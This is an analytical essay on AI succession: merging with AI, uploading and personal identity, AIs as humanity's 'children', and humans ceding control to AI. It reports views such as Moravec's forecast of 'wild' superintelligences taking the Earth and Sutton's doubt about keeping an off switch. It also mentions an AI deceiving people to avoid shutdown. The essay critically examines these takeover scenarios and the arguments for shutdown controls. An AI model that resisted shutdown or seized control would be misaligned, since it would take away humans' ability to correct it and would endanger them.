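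Kurzweil answers that superhuman AI will help us design the interfaces. It may well do so, but then superhuman AI has to come first. By his own dates, about sixteen years pass between AI that matches us and full merger, and for much of that time AIs would be more capable than humans who had not yet merged with them. Something other than merger would have to keep those years from being "us versus AI".

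Kurzweil's use of "we" hides this gap. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes his claim in the book that "the AIs will become part of us", so that whatever they do, we will be the ones doing it. This is true of an AI that a person directs through an implant. But if the AI has the ideas and the person only receives them, "we" did the work only in the loose sense in which football fans say "we won" about their team.

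### Merger as a defence

Altman's case for merger rests more on fear. He reasons that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, so he thinks it would be better for everyone to be on one team whose members care about each other. He therefore calls merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he says, humans may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Musk echoed the bootloader phrase in October 2026.

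Altman's argument depends on a much closer union than his definition of the merge requires. Becoming close friends with a chatbot doesn't give humans and AIs the same interests. Even implants would unite people only with the AIs in their own heads, and companies could still build AIs that weren't connected to anyone. The conflict might also recur between people who had merged and people who hadn't.

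Altman also writes that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". This fits oddly with merger, because descendants are other people, and their parents don't live on in them. Altman doesn't say in the essay whether the descendants are machines, enhanced humans or our own later selves.

Altman's recent language is more reassuring. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, and contrasts this with his 2017 essay. The two views are easier to reconcile than the contrast suggests, since anyone who hopes for a merge also hopes to augment people. Altman also remains interested in brain interfaces. A critical blog post, *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), reports that OpenAI led an investment in January 2026 in Merge Labs, his startup in the field.

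Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reluctantly suggested that people merge with AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him how a world with many powerful AIs could go well. Sutskever first answered that the earliest of them should care about sentient life, which might keep things good for quite some time. He was less sure about the long run. He said a generous income for everyone would depend on a government, and governments don't last. Each person could have an AI that earned money for them, argued for their interests in politics and reported back to them. But the person would say "Great, keep it up" and no longer take part, which Sutskever thought precarious.

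Sutskever's solution was for people to become "part-AI" through an advanced version of Neuralink. The person would then receive all of the AI's understanding and be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He said twice that he didn't like this answer, telling Patel, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution." He offered merger as a fallback for a problem to which he saw no better long-term answer, not as something he hoped for.

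Merging with AI may not keep people involved in decisions, either. Sutskever describes understanding that flows from the AI to the person, but a person could understand every decision the AI makes without influencing any of them. To remain a participant, the person would also need to influence the AI and contribute something it couldn't do better alone. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that fusing with machines could let humans keep their grasp on the world, and it faces the same difficulty.

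### Agüera y Arcas and symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas rejects the idea of a contest for dominance, which worries Altman. His 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* treats AI as the latest of a few major evolutionary transitions, a concept he takes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, entities that could once reproduce independently join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information hold the whole together. Complex cells arose this way from simpler ones, and animals from single cells.

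On this view, merger began long before computers and requires no surgery. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the book's last chapter, compares city dwellers, who could no longer survive alone, to the cells of a body. The Industrial Revolution joined people to engines, electricity bound them together more tightly, and AI adds minds that learned from human culture. Agüera y Arcas therefore regards AI as a form of human intelligence. He considers mind uploading unrealistic for a long time to come and advises against trying it except on one's deathbed, because the scan would destroy the brain.

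In a conversation about the book *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss the idea that humans have had their run and something else will now take over. Agüera y Arcas disagrees with it "because everything persists". Bacteria did not vanish when complex cells appeared; they gained new places to live, later including our guts. He calls the expectation that a new kind of entity will replace us "dominance-hierarchy thinking" and says it applies the logic of monkeys fighting over mates to relations between species, where that logic makes little sense.

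He admits that there have been die-offs and collapses, which makes the argument considerably less comforting. The survival of bacteria as a group is little evidence that any one species will survive, and humans are one species. The bacteria that merged are an even less encouraging example. Some became mitochondria, which power our cells. Mitochondria are everywhere and in no danger of extinction, but they can't live on their own and don't control where we go. A human in the same position would have survived, but in a way few people would want.

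Agüera y Arcas also argues that AIs depend on people, crops and human culture even more than we do, so they have no reason to fight us for our food or our place. This is true now, because people run the power stations and make the chips. But he predicts in the same chapter that AIs with robot bodies will soon take on an enormous range of physical work. The more of it they do, the less they will need us, and the partnership could become one-sided.

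He expects that recognisable humans will probably still exist in ten thousand years if we don't make a mess of things, but not in ten million. He also expects identity to "drift, branch, and hybridize", and "we" to mean something different within a century. He uses the word more candidly than Kurzweil does, but someone who asks whether *we* will persist can't assume that his "yes" refers to people like us.

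### When does merger become replacement?

A made-up example shows how merger could shade into replacement without anyone losing anything. Suppose that a person's biological brain supplies 1 unit of thinking power and never changes. They add a machine part that also starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. After *n* years, the biological share of the whole is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

The brain's share of the whole's power starts at a half and falls to 1/33, or about 3 per cent, after five years and 1/1025, or about 0.1 per cent, after ten. If the whole became a million times as powerful as the brain alone, as Kurzweil predicts, the brain's share would be one in a million. At this rate, that would take about twenty years.

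The Neanderthals show roughly what a small share can amount to. They interbred with our ancestors, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, some twenty times the biological share after ten years in the example. We normally say that the Neanderthals died out, since nobody alive is one, even though you could say that they merged with us.

But having most of the computing power doesn't mean having control. Patel made a related point to Sutskever, that ancient drives from the brainstem still direct the much newer cortex, which works out what success means in the modern world and then pursues it to satisfy those drives. A biological brain that set the goals for a vast machine part could likewise remain in charge with 0.1 per cent of the computing power, or much less.

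Whether this is a merger or a replacement then depends on whether the machine part serves the biological part. One test is to imagine the biological part falling asleep. If the whole stopped, or drifted away from what the person wanted, the person was still contributing something that mattered. If it carried on exactly as before, the brain was no longer contributing anything, and the machine had in effect replaced the person. This could happen without anyone ever choosing it, because each yearly upgrade would be sensible and anyone who stopped upgrading would fall behind neighbours who continued.

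The test doesn't help with uploading, because no biological part remains to fall asleep. Uploading counts as merger only if the resulting machine is the same person who was uploaded.

### Would the person survive?

Moravec thought a person could survive merging with a machine. In his view, which he called pattern-identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body. If the process survives, so does the person, and "the rest is mere jelly". Kurzweil devotes a chapter, "Who Am I?", to this question.

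In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers weighs a pessimistic and an optimistic argument about whether a person would survive being uploaded to a computer. The pessimist supposes that a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs a copy on a computer. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave is surely still Dave, so DigiDave is someone new. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. The pessimist concludes that a person dies if the scan destroys their brain.

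In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave₀ is the patient at the start, and Dave₁₀₀ is the patient after a hundred months, when the brain is wholly artificial. It seems absurd that a 1 per cent change would kill him, so Dave₁ is the same person as Dave₀, Dave₂ is the same person as Dave₁, and so on. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. It follows that Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀, so Dave has survived.

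One objection is that small steps can add up to a large difference, as when a man goes bald hair by hair. But baldness comes in degrees, and we usually suppose that being a particular person doesn't. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that one of the monthly swaps killed Dave, or accept that he can be partly the same person. The argument is also a problem for the pessimist, because if Dave survives a hundred monthly swaps, he presumably survives a hundred swaps in an hour, and a fast enough series is very like an upload that destroys the brain.

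Chalmers defends the assumption that the circuits would be conscious. If experience faded as neurons were replaced, at some stage Dave would see only the palest pink and sincerely report bright red, while still reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind. It is implausible, but we base that judgment on people with ordinary brains, and no one has observed a person whose brain is partly silicon. Chalmers concludes that he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body. He is less confident about the other methods.

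The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who tries to merge with AI may die and leave behind a being that has their memories. She mainly disputes the view that we are patterns, because a pattern can be copied many times and one person can't be several people. A defender of that view could add that the pattern must follow a continuous path through space, as a body does when it crosses a room. That would rule out the extra copies, but also ordinary uploading, in which information leaves a brain and appears in a computer elsewhere.

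Her objection also applies to enhancement without uploading, which might change a person's memories and character so drastically that the result would be someone else. Since we don't know what makes someone the same person over time, or whether chips could support consciousness, she recommends "metaphysical humility" to anyone considering enhancement.

Derek Parfit offered a way around the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that we should care whether someone in the future will have our memories, intentions and character, connected to ours in the right way, rather than whether that person is us. Having two such successors would be about as good as having one. On this view, even if Schneider is right that the upload isn't Dave, Dave can still have nearly everything he wanted from survival. That might console a dying man, but it would hardly console a healthy one who woke up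 after the scan and heard that the clinic would now kill him because the copy had worked.

Even by Parfit's generous standard, little of the original person would survive in the long run Moravec describes. Someone who mostly remembers other people's lives, and has rewritten their own character several times, has few connections left to the person who had the operation. If Schneider is right about uploading, then uploading all of humanity would mean that everyone had died. Asking the uploads would not reveal this, because they would all remember going in for the operation and would say that it went well.

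### Who could join, and what happens to those who decline

Forecasts of merger are usually about humans in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* criticises Altman's essay and its many imitators for treating the merge as fate and assuming that it will happen to the whole species. If everyone accepted a complete merger, no biological humans would remain. Torres argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that Altman's good outcome would therefore end our species too.

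Some people would merge with AI before others. Kurzweil said at MIT that the coming advances in health would "start" with people who are most diligent about their health, and brain implants would presumably also start with people who could pay. He could fairly reply that smartphones spread from almost nobody to most of the world in under two decades, but a delay matters more when the machine part doubles every year. In the example above, someone still waiting after ten years has 1 unit of thinking power against their neighbour's 1,025. They might catch up in a day by buying the latest model, but the neighbour would have had ten years to make the rules.

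Others would refuse, but competition could push them to change their minds without anyone forcing them. *Pattern Identity* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1994 that billions of uploads could live and work in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. Hanson expected wages to fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a human body. People who kept their bodies would then have to live on property, public support or charity.

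Moravec's story ends with a civilisation that combines all the life of the solar system and spreads outwards, turning lifeless matter into mind. He would upload dolphins, elephants and whales so that their thoughts could enrich ours, and store the information from simpler creatures in data banks. He doesn't discuss how animals would agree to be uploaded, or what would happen to humans who didn't agree.

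For people who don't merge, merger would look much like an AI takeover, because beings far more capable than they are would run the world. But if uploading preserves a person's identity, some of those beings would be their relatives. An uploaded grandmother might well keep looking after her grandchildren, at least until she edited her own character or came to remember mostly other people's families.

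## The claim that AIs are humanity's children

People who hope to merge with AI want to survive, but calling AIs our children offers less than that. Most parents are glad that someone they made and raised will be around after they die, and the comparison suggests that we could feel the same way about machines that outlive us.

### Moravec's mind children and the fate of their parents

Moravec named the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that humans pass on genes through their bodies and culture through nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but Moravec expected machines to take over that work. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA would be "out of a job". He also noted that when people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives,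 but much of what they learned is lost. Machines could inherit the cultural half of us, which is why he called them children of the mind.

Moravec foresees a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The word "usurped" fits poorly with parental pride, because a usurper takes a position that belongs to someone else.

Moravec worked out the details over the next ten years. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), humans first retire. Governments tax robot-run corporations, pay everyone a pension and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Humans stay in charge because only they can vote. Moravec has few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. Anyone who wants to become a robot must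 leave Earth and give up their legal standing as a human.

Moravec thought events in space would end the retirement. Corporations would set up research divisions on asteroids, and when a parent company failed, its division would carry on alone and rewrite itself without direction from human voters. In Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for Wired, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected these machines to use up the materials around them and eventually want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but the takeover would be "swift and painless".

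When Platt called this our demise, Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He also expected the robots to re-create us in simulations, out of interest in their own past. Platt also reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

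By the time of his next book, *Robot*, Moravec put it more gently. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that we should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He adds that since some children "can be convinced to care for elderly parents", we could build "tame" superintelligences to support us for a while, though the future would belong to the "wild" ones.

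Moravec therefore predicts replacement. His comparison with a new generation leaves out that when human adults die, their children are human and have human children of their own. If the next generation consists only of robots, the death of the adults is also the terminal extinction of Homo sapiens.

### Minsky's answer

Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), written for Scientific American, answers its title question with "Yes, but they will be our children." Most of the essay is about repairing and enhancing ourselves. Medicine has raised the average life span but not the maximum, which seems to be about 115 years. Our brains also learn slowly. Minsky cites experiments in which people remembered no more than about two bits per second. He calculates that at this rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would remember about three billion bits, less than a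 compact disc holds. He proposes that we eventually replace every part of the body and brain, and admits that we would then be "making ourselves into machines".

He then considers whether machines will replace us. He sees little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and says he prefers Moravec's attitude that the machines are our mind children. But parents and children are also an "us" and a "them", because they are separate people who can quarrel, and one can die and leave property to the other. People who replace their own brains piece by piece and survive the process have no heirs, because they are still alive. Scientific American's summary of the essay answers the title question with "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", which describes merger and doesn't mention children.

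Elsewhere in the essay, Minsky clearly means new beings. He asks what our mind children should know, how many of them we should produce and who should decide what they are like. He doesn't answer these questions, and says that no popular ethical system has proved able to meet such challenges.

Minsky also explains in the essay that natural selection seldom favours genes that keep adults alive once their young can manage alone, and may even favour offspring that don't have to compete with living parents. His example is a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, although it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Humans may live longer than other primates, he suggests, because our young need parents and even grandparents to pass on survival tips. AIs that had already learned everything we know would not need us for that, so we would be more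 like the octopus, whose young can manage without it. Minsky doesn't recommend that parents die to make room for their offspring, and he finds it worrying that so many people are resigned to dying.

Some people still confuse having a child with continuing oneself. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with an AI researcher's memory of a Silicon Valley dinner party. The host marvelled that his guests were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, since they could upload their consciousness instead. But a successful upload would be a way for a person to avoid dying, not a way to have a child.

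### Sutton's off button

Sutton used the analogy to argue about control when he spoke to Price for the autumn 2025 Wall Street Journal essay. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children. He asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off if it did the wrong thing, and complained that in the AI debate "It's just assumed we want to be able to control them."

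No decent parent would want a button that turns off their child, but most of the reasons don't apply to AI. Turning off a child would kill it, whereas engineers who turn off an AI can keep a copy of everything it has learned and start it again later, which is closer to putting someone under anaesthetic. If the AI were conscious, we would still need a good reason to turn it off, and a stronger one to leave it off.

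There are also other ways to stop a child. Parents can carry a toddler away from the road, and the police and courts can stop an adult who turns violent. These methods work because no child grows up to be stronger than everyone else put together. A superintelligence might become that strong, and then the button would have to replace all of these methods. Parents also know roughly what to expect because billions of people have raised children before them, whereas nobody has raised a superintelligence.

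A defender of Sutton could reply that a child who knew about the button would be afraid of its parents, hide its mistakes and try to break the button. An AI might do the same, and people would then be less safe than if they had earned its trust. This is a good reason to be open with AIs about when we would turn them off. It is a weaker reason to do without a button, because we might badly need to stop an AI that would deceive us to avoid being turned off.

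Moravec wanted far more control than a button provides. He hoped to build laws so deeply into the robot corporations that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Calling AIs our children evidently doesn't settle how much freedom they should have, because Moravec and Sutton both do so and still disagree. Moravec would keep the AIs on Earth in bondage, while Sutton questions whether we should control AIs at all.

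Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. But parents who would never turn off their child have not agreed to let the child kill them. And the fact that most species go extinct doesn't make it right to wipe out humanity, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't make murder right.

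Parents may be the hardest people to convince that AIs are humanity's children. Slashdot also reports that Lanier had been hearing an idea at AI conferences that he called "crazy", which was that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Anyone who believes this regards parental love as a source of bias, so they can't consistently use it as the model for how we should feel about AIs.

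### What makes someone a child?

An AI has some of the features that make someone a child and lacks others.

AIs lack *biological descent* from humans, but this matters less than it might seem, because adopted children are children too. Platt mentions that Moravec had two stepchildren. A defender could add that any one ancestor's genetic contribution shrinks quickly, since an ancestor ten generations back supplies on average only 1/1,024 of a person's DNA. But the rest of that DNA also comes from humans, so a family line can lose nearly all trace of one ancestor and still be fully human.

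The comparison to *upbringing* fits better. In 1988 Moravec compared machines to newborns that needed "parental care and hovering attention", and engineers today train and correct their models at length. However, human babies have evolved to become attached to whoever looks after them. An AI has to get that attachment from its training, and its trainers can't easily tell an AI that cares about people from one that has learned to act as if it does. A few companies also do all of this training, so most of humanity has no part in bringing AIs up.

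The *likeness* between AIs and humans is uneven. A language model can write a condolence letter that sounds human, but it has no body and can run as a million copies at once. Minsky imagined mind children that think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us.

The lives of AIs and humans overlap, at least at first. In a family, power passes to the children over decades, and they later grow old themselves. The children have a selfish reason to treat the old decently, because they will one day depend on the young. An AI that didn't age wouldn't have that reason.

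*Mutual care* is the feature that matters most to the parents and the one we can count on least. Even in human families, parents usually love their children more than their children love them, so anyone hoping that AIs will look after us is relying on the weaker side of that relationship. Moravec says that care from tame superintelligences would require "advance planning and diligent maintenance", which sounds more like the upkeep of a machine than a child's affection. He also expects robot corporations to understand their customers well enough to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers", which would make the AIs the parents and humans their permanent children.

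### Made by us, taught by us, or sharing our values?

Moravec calls the machines our children because they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", as quoted in the publisher's description of *Robot* on AbeBooks. But an AI could grow from us and learn our skills without sharing our goals and values.

The first is descent by design, meaning that people make AIs. But people also make landmines, and nobody calls those our children. Makers are still responsible for what they make, and must treat it decently if it can suffer and protect everyone else from it if it is dangerous.

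The second is descent by training. A language model learns from what people have written, which is a much richer inheritance than Moravec could point to in 1988. But that writing includes our cruelty as well as our kindness, and it is possible to know what people value without valuing it, as a con artist does. This tie might also weaken, because an AI that learned mainly from its own experience, as Sutton would like, would inherit less from us than one trained on our writing.

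Shared values would be the most reassuring tie between humans and AIs, but design and training don't guarantee them, and Moravec's forecast suggests that they wouldn't last. In *The Age of Robots*, the laws that people build into corporations matter less and less once the corporations' orphaned divisions start redesigning themselves. In another article, Moravec writes that in the very long run "the ancestral individual is always doomed", because competition gradually erodes its heritage.

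Moravec still expects the machines to behave decently, because beings that live forever and remember billions of others would find a good reputation extremely useful. This incentive is plausible among equals who want to trade, but it would do less to protect someone with nothing to offer. He says in the same article that rivals may routinely absorb humans who wait too long on Earth before turning themselves into machines.

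### What would parents accept?

If AIs were our children in every sense that matters, we would have reason to wish them well, give them a good start and be glad that they would outlive us. They still wouldn't be entitled to displace us. Parents don't accept that their children may throw them out of the house, and an heir who kills someone to inherit from them usually loses the inheritance.

People have even less reason to accept being displaced by other people's children than by their own. If my neighbours' son takes my home, his parents' pride in him doesn't console me. Those who call AIs "our children" are asking billions of people who have had no say in building AI to feel like parents of something a few companies made.

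Kinship doesn't show that the offspring are good, either. Murderers have parents, who may love them and still hope the police catch them. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* includes a "Descendants" scenario in which AIs replace us but give us a graceful exit. They behave well because Tegmark describes them that way, and being our descendants would not be enough to make real AIs behave well.

Moravec answered some of this when he told Platt that nobody would force the change on anyone, because people would choose it in the market. They would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that could learn, then one that talked like a person and had their interests at heart, and they would like each one. People may well adopt robots this way, but in his account they never buy the superintelligent wildlife that finally takes the Earth. He was also less sure about choice than this suggests, since he said in the same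 conversation that "progress is inflicted on people" and that those who objected would get used to it.

His better reply is that humans can't last forever as they are. An ice age, an incurable disease or a comet will eventually wipe us out, but beings who aren't tied to one planet or to fragile bodies could survive. That is an excellent reason to have such descendants, but not a reason for us to disappear before such a disaster happens, just as having grown-up children doesn't give people a reason to die early.

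A defender could also argue that our heirs will become strange to us either way. Our biological descendants in a million years will probably be as strange to us as any robot, and few people worry about that, so the defender could say we should be able to accept strange heirs in a hundred years too. On the slow route, though, every generation raises the next and lives out its life, and nobody ever has to make way for a stranger. Whether the fast route would be as peaceful depends on what the AIs are like and what they do.

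### Which successors could we be glad of?

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tells two stories about AI succession. In the first, AIs resemble humans but are smarter. They live peacefully beside us for a while, then settle the galaxy together with some cyborgs, remember us fondly and make art as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including all records of human history. Humans built the AIs in both stories, so their being our offspring can't explain why the first is better.

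Alexander hopes that people like Page are thinking about several traits in a successor. One is consciousness, which Shiller and Faggella also want. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but allows that only a few kinds of information processing may produce consciousness. Another trait is individuality. He would be more willing to accept a society of distinct AIs than a hive mind, and he isn't sure which a million copies of one model would be.

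He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would need some science, since even one that only makes paperclips needs physics. It might not have music, because music may be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, and a process that ruthlessly improved an AI for one purpose could remove it. Insisting on music could be parochial, since a successor without it might have something better, but the paperclip maker would have nothing in its place.

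Alexander thinks that people who merged with AIs would soon fall behind AIs working by themselves, so our successors would by default be separate beings. He compares this to chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Alexander argues that even a successor with every trait on the list might not be acceptable. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to fight them, and he doesn't think this would be speciesist, any more than it was racist of Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. He puts the basic rights to life, liberty and property first,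 and thinks aliens who ignore them are less superior than they believe.

The example also counts against the descendant framing. If we had built the fleet ourselves, we might feel more grief and guilt about fighting it, but we would have the same right to fight. Something people made and taught may be more likely than an alien to turn out conscious, curious and kind, so kinship can count as evidence of those traits. Alexander thinks good successors won't appear by default. He argues that making a species we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate.

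### Who decides what counts as an heir?

Even if we knew everything an AI had received from us, we would still have to decide whether to count it as our heir. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) formally separates these two questions. The paper is mainly about AI systems that people copy, retrain or otherwise modify, but Shkrob intends the framework to cover biological and institutional lineages too.

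Suppose a change *f* turns system *x* into system *y*, and *c* is a feature of *x*, such as its honesty. Shkrob writes R_f(*c*) for the set of features of *y* that could count as descendants of *c*. Over a series of changes, a feature is "preserved" if it has exactly one descendant at every stage. It is "diluted" if it always has at least one and at some stage has more. It is "dead" if at some stage it has none, and it then stays dead, because nothing can descend from an empty set. By the same logic, if the first AIs to run the world didn't care about humans, later AIs could not inherit that care from them and would have to acquire it some other way.

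The framework deliberately leaves open which descendant is the heir. Shkrob calls choosing the heir "recognition" and shows that structure alone sometimes can't settle the choice. If swapping two descendants would leave the whole structure unchanged, any rule based only on structure must treat them the same. For example, if an engineer makes two identical copies of a model and deletes the original, no fact about the copies makes one of them the true successor, so choosing a single heir requires a reason from outside the structure.

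Our grandchildren and our AIs differ in many ways, and we have to choose which differences count. Only our grandchildren are heirs if we go by genes, but the AIs may be if we go by who can best carry on physics. Moravec wrote "I consider these future machines our progeny", which accurately presents this as a decision. Other people can know the same facts and decide differently. They can also recognise both as heirs, as parents do when they have a second child, and then neither has to make way for the other.

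Shkrob also wants it to be possible to correct a decision that wrongly excludes a true successor. The opposite mistake would be to recognise AIs as our heirs when they lack whatever we had hoped to pass on. We could correct that mistake only if we were still alive to discover it, just as parents can change their will only while they are alive.

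## The claim that humans will live on but no longer be in charge

Ceded control means that humans go on living but no longer decide the course of the world, much as parents can, within their own lifetime, hand the family business to their children. The claim appeals to people who find replacement horrifying and merger far-fetched, because nobody has to die or become a machine.

The claim comes in three versions. AIs might leave humans alone, as we leave most ants alone. They might look after us, as we look after pets. Or humans and AIs might deal with each other as independent parties, for example by trading. Someone who says humans and AIs will "coexist" could mean any of these.

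### How much control would humans lose?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A train passenger, for example, doesn't steer but has still chosen where to go. Humanity would have ceded control if it could no longer choose its goals or change them.

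The same paper summarises Bales's account of three ways in which AI could disempower people. In domination, AIs actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Ceded control requires only disenfranchisement, but people who had lost their say would have no way to stop the AIs from dominating or incapacitating them as well.

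### AIs that lose interest in us

Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave Earth. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he points out that space is hostile to humans but friendly to well-designed robots, and that it holds far more resources than "our thin film of biosphere". He predicts that self-copying robot factories will start in the asteroid belt and transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. The AIs will travel as data sent by radio from transmitters to receivers.

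He expects a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals to compete and collaborate in quickly changing niches, with no single AI in control. Uploaded humans could try to join in, but they would have to change "beyond recognition" to keep up. He therefore predicts that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence through the cosmos. "But that's OK," he writes, because humanity is an important step towards greater complexity but not the last. At a United Nations summit the same year, he said that AIs would expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

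This forecast covers who settles space but leaves open what happens on Earth. Schmidhuber addressed that in a BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians are interested in politicians and frogs in frogs, so he said superintelligent AIs will be interested in each other. He added that we don't kill ants just because we are smarter, and that there are still far more ants than people.

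Frogs are a poor example, because people have almost nothing against them and yet about two in five amphibian species now face extinction, largely because of lost habitat and disease. Ants can't build a rival to us, but humans could build another superintelligence, so an AI that had no interest in people might still act to prevent that.

In his essay, Schmidhuber expects some AIs to protect humans because they will still be studying life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". That condition is worrying because he also expects these AIs to become extremely good at understanding things.

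He is less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he says that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He says that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their AIs goals that partly conflict with those of humans, and physics and the supply of resources will eventually determine which goals prevail. This fits badly with his comparison with ants, because if the supply of resources determines which AIs flourish, an AI that leaves a usable planet alone gives up something a less scrupulous rival might take.

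### What would it cost to spare the Earth?

The sacrifice could be tiny. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches us it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, about 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc with the Earth's own radius *R*, 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the total is

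πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. AIs that collected all the rest would lose as much energy in a year as the Sun gives off in a seventieth of a second. It seems that even a slightly generous superintelligence would let us keep our daylight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, replied to this argument in a 2024 essay. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then roughly 170 billion dollars, comes to about 77 dollars. Arnault would not miss the money, but he won't send it to you just because you ask. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that didn't care about humans at all would likewise have no reason to give up even a trivial share of its resources for them.

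The reply is correct about an AI that doesn't care about us at all. Still, an AI would need to care only slightly to spare us, because leaving us our sunlight would take so little of the Sun's output. Rich people do give money to strangers, though seldom to any particular stranger who asks, and an AI that had learned from human writing might pick up a weak form of the same habit. If it valued our survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of everything it could do with the Sun, it would have reason to spare us. But an AI that cared so little might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand humans in a reserve, or with recordings of us.

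Ignoring us wouldn't be enough to keep us safe, either, unless Schmidhuber's AIs also left the Sun alone. If they surrounded it with collectors, the Earth would go dark unless they deliberately left a gap for sunlight. Someone would have to plan the gap and stop other AIs from filling it, perhaps for billions of years.

The Earth also looks least valuable when judged by the sunlight it receives, but it contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The whole asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber's factories would start, has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass, so AIs that wanted rock and metal could use up the belt, and the Earth would be among the nearest large supplies left. Moravec expected much the same of his superintelligent "wildlife".

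Timing also matters. Until AIs leave for space, all their resources are on Earth, so sparing it would mean giving up all of them rather than a billionth. AIs might be generous once they had far more resources, but humans would first have to survive the period when AIs were powerful and still confined to Earth.

### AIs that look after us

In the second version, humans' successors provide for them as well as tolerating them. Goertzel's "legacy humans" could fit either version, since the phrase doesn't specify whether anyone provides for them. In Truthdig, Torres imagines them in pens, like gorillas in a zoo, or as pets whose posthuman owners feed them every day, but these images are not Goertzel's. In computing, a "legacy" system is an old program that a company keeps running because something still depends on it, and usually switches off when nothing does.

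Musk makes a friendlier comparison. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, he recently repeated his long-held view that superintelligence would make humans "like pet Labradors", but he also backs technology to amplify the human brain. Many Labradors have excellent lives, but their owners decide where they live and whether they have puppies, and breeders decide what the next generation is like. People kept the version of the dog they preferred, while the breed's ancestor, the St John's water dog of Newfoundland, died out in the 1980s.

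Many people who would reject the word "successionist" accept some form of AI guardianship. Teslo, writing three weeks after moving to San Francisco, found that many people there saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One was the resigned builder who called it better than everyone dying. Teslo struggled to get a concrete account of how such rule would work or how most of humanity would consent to it.

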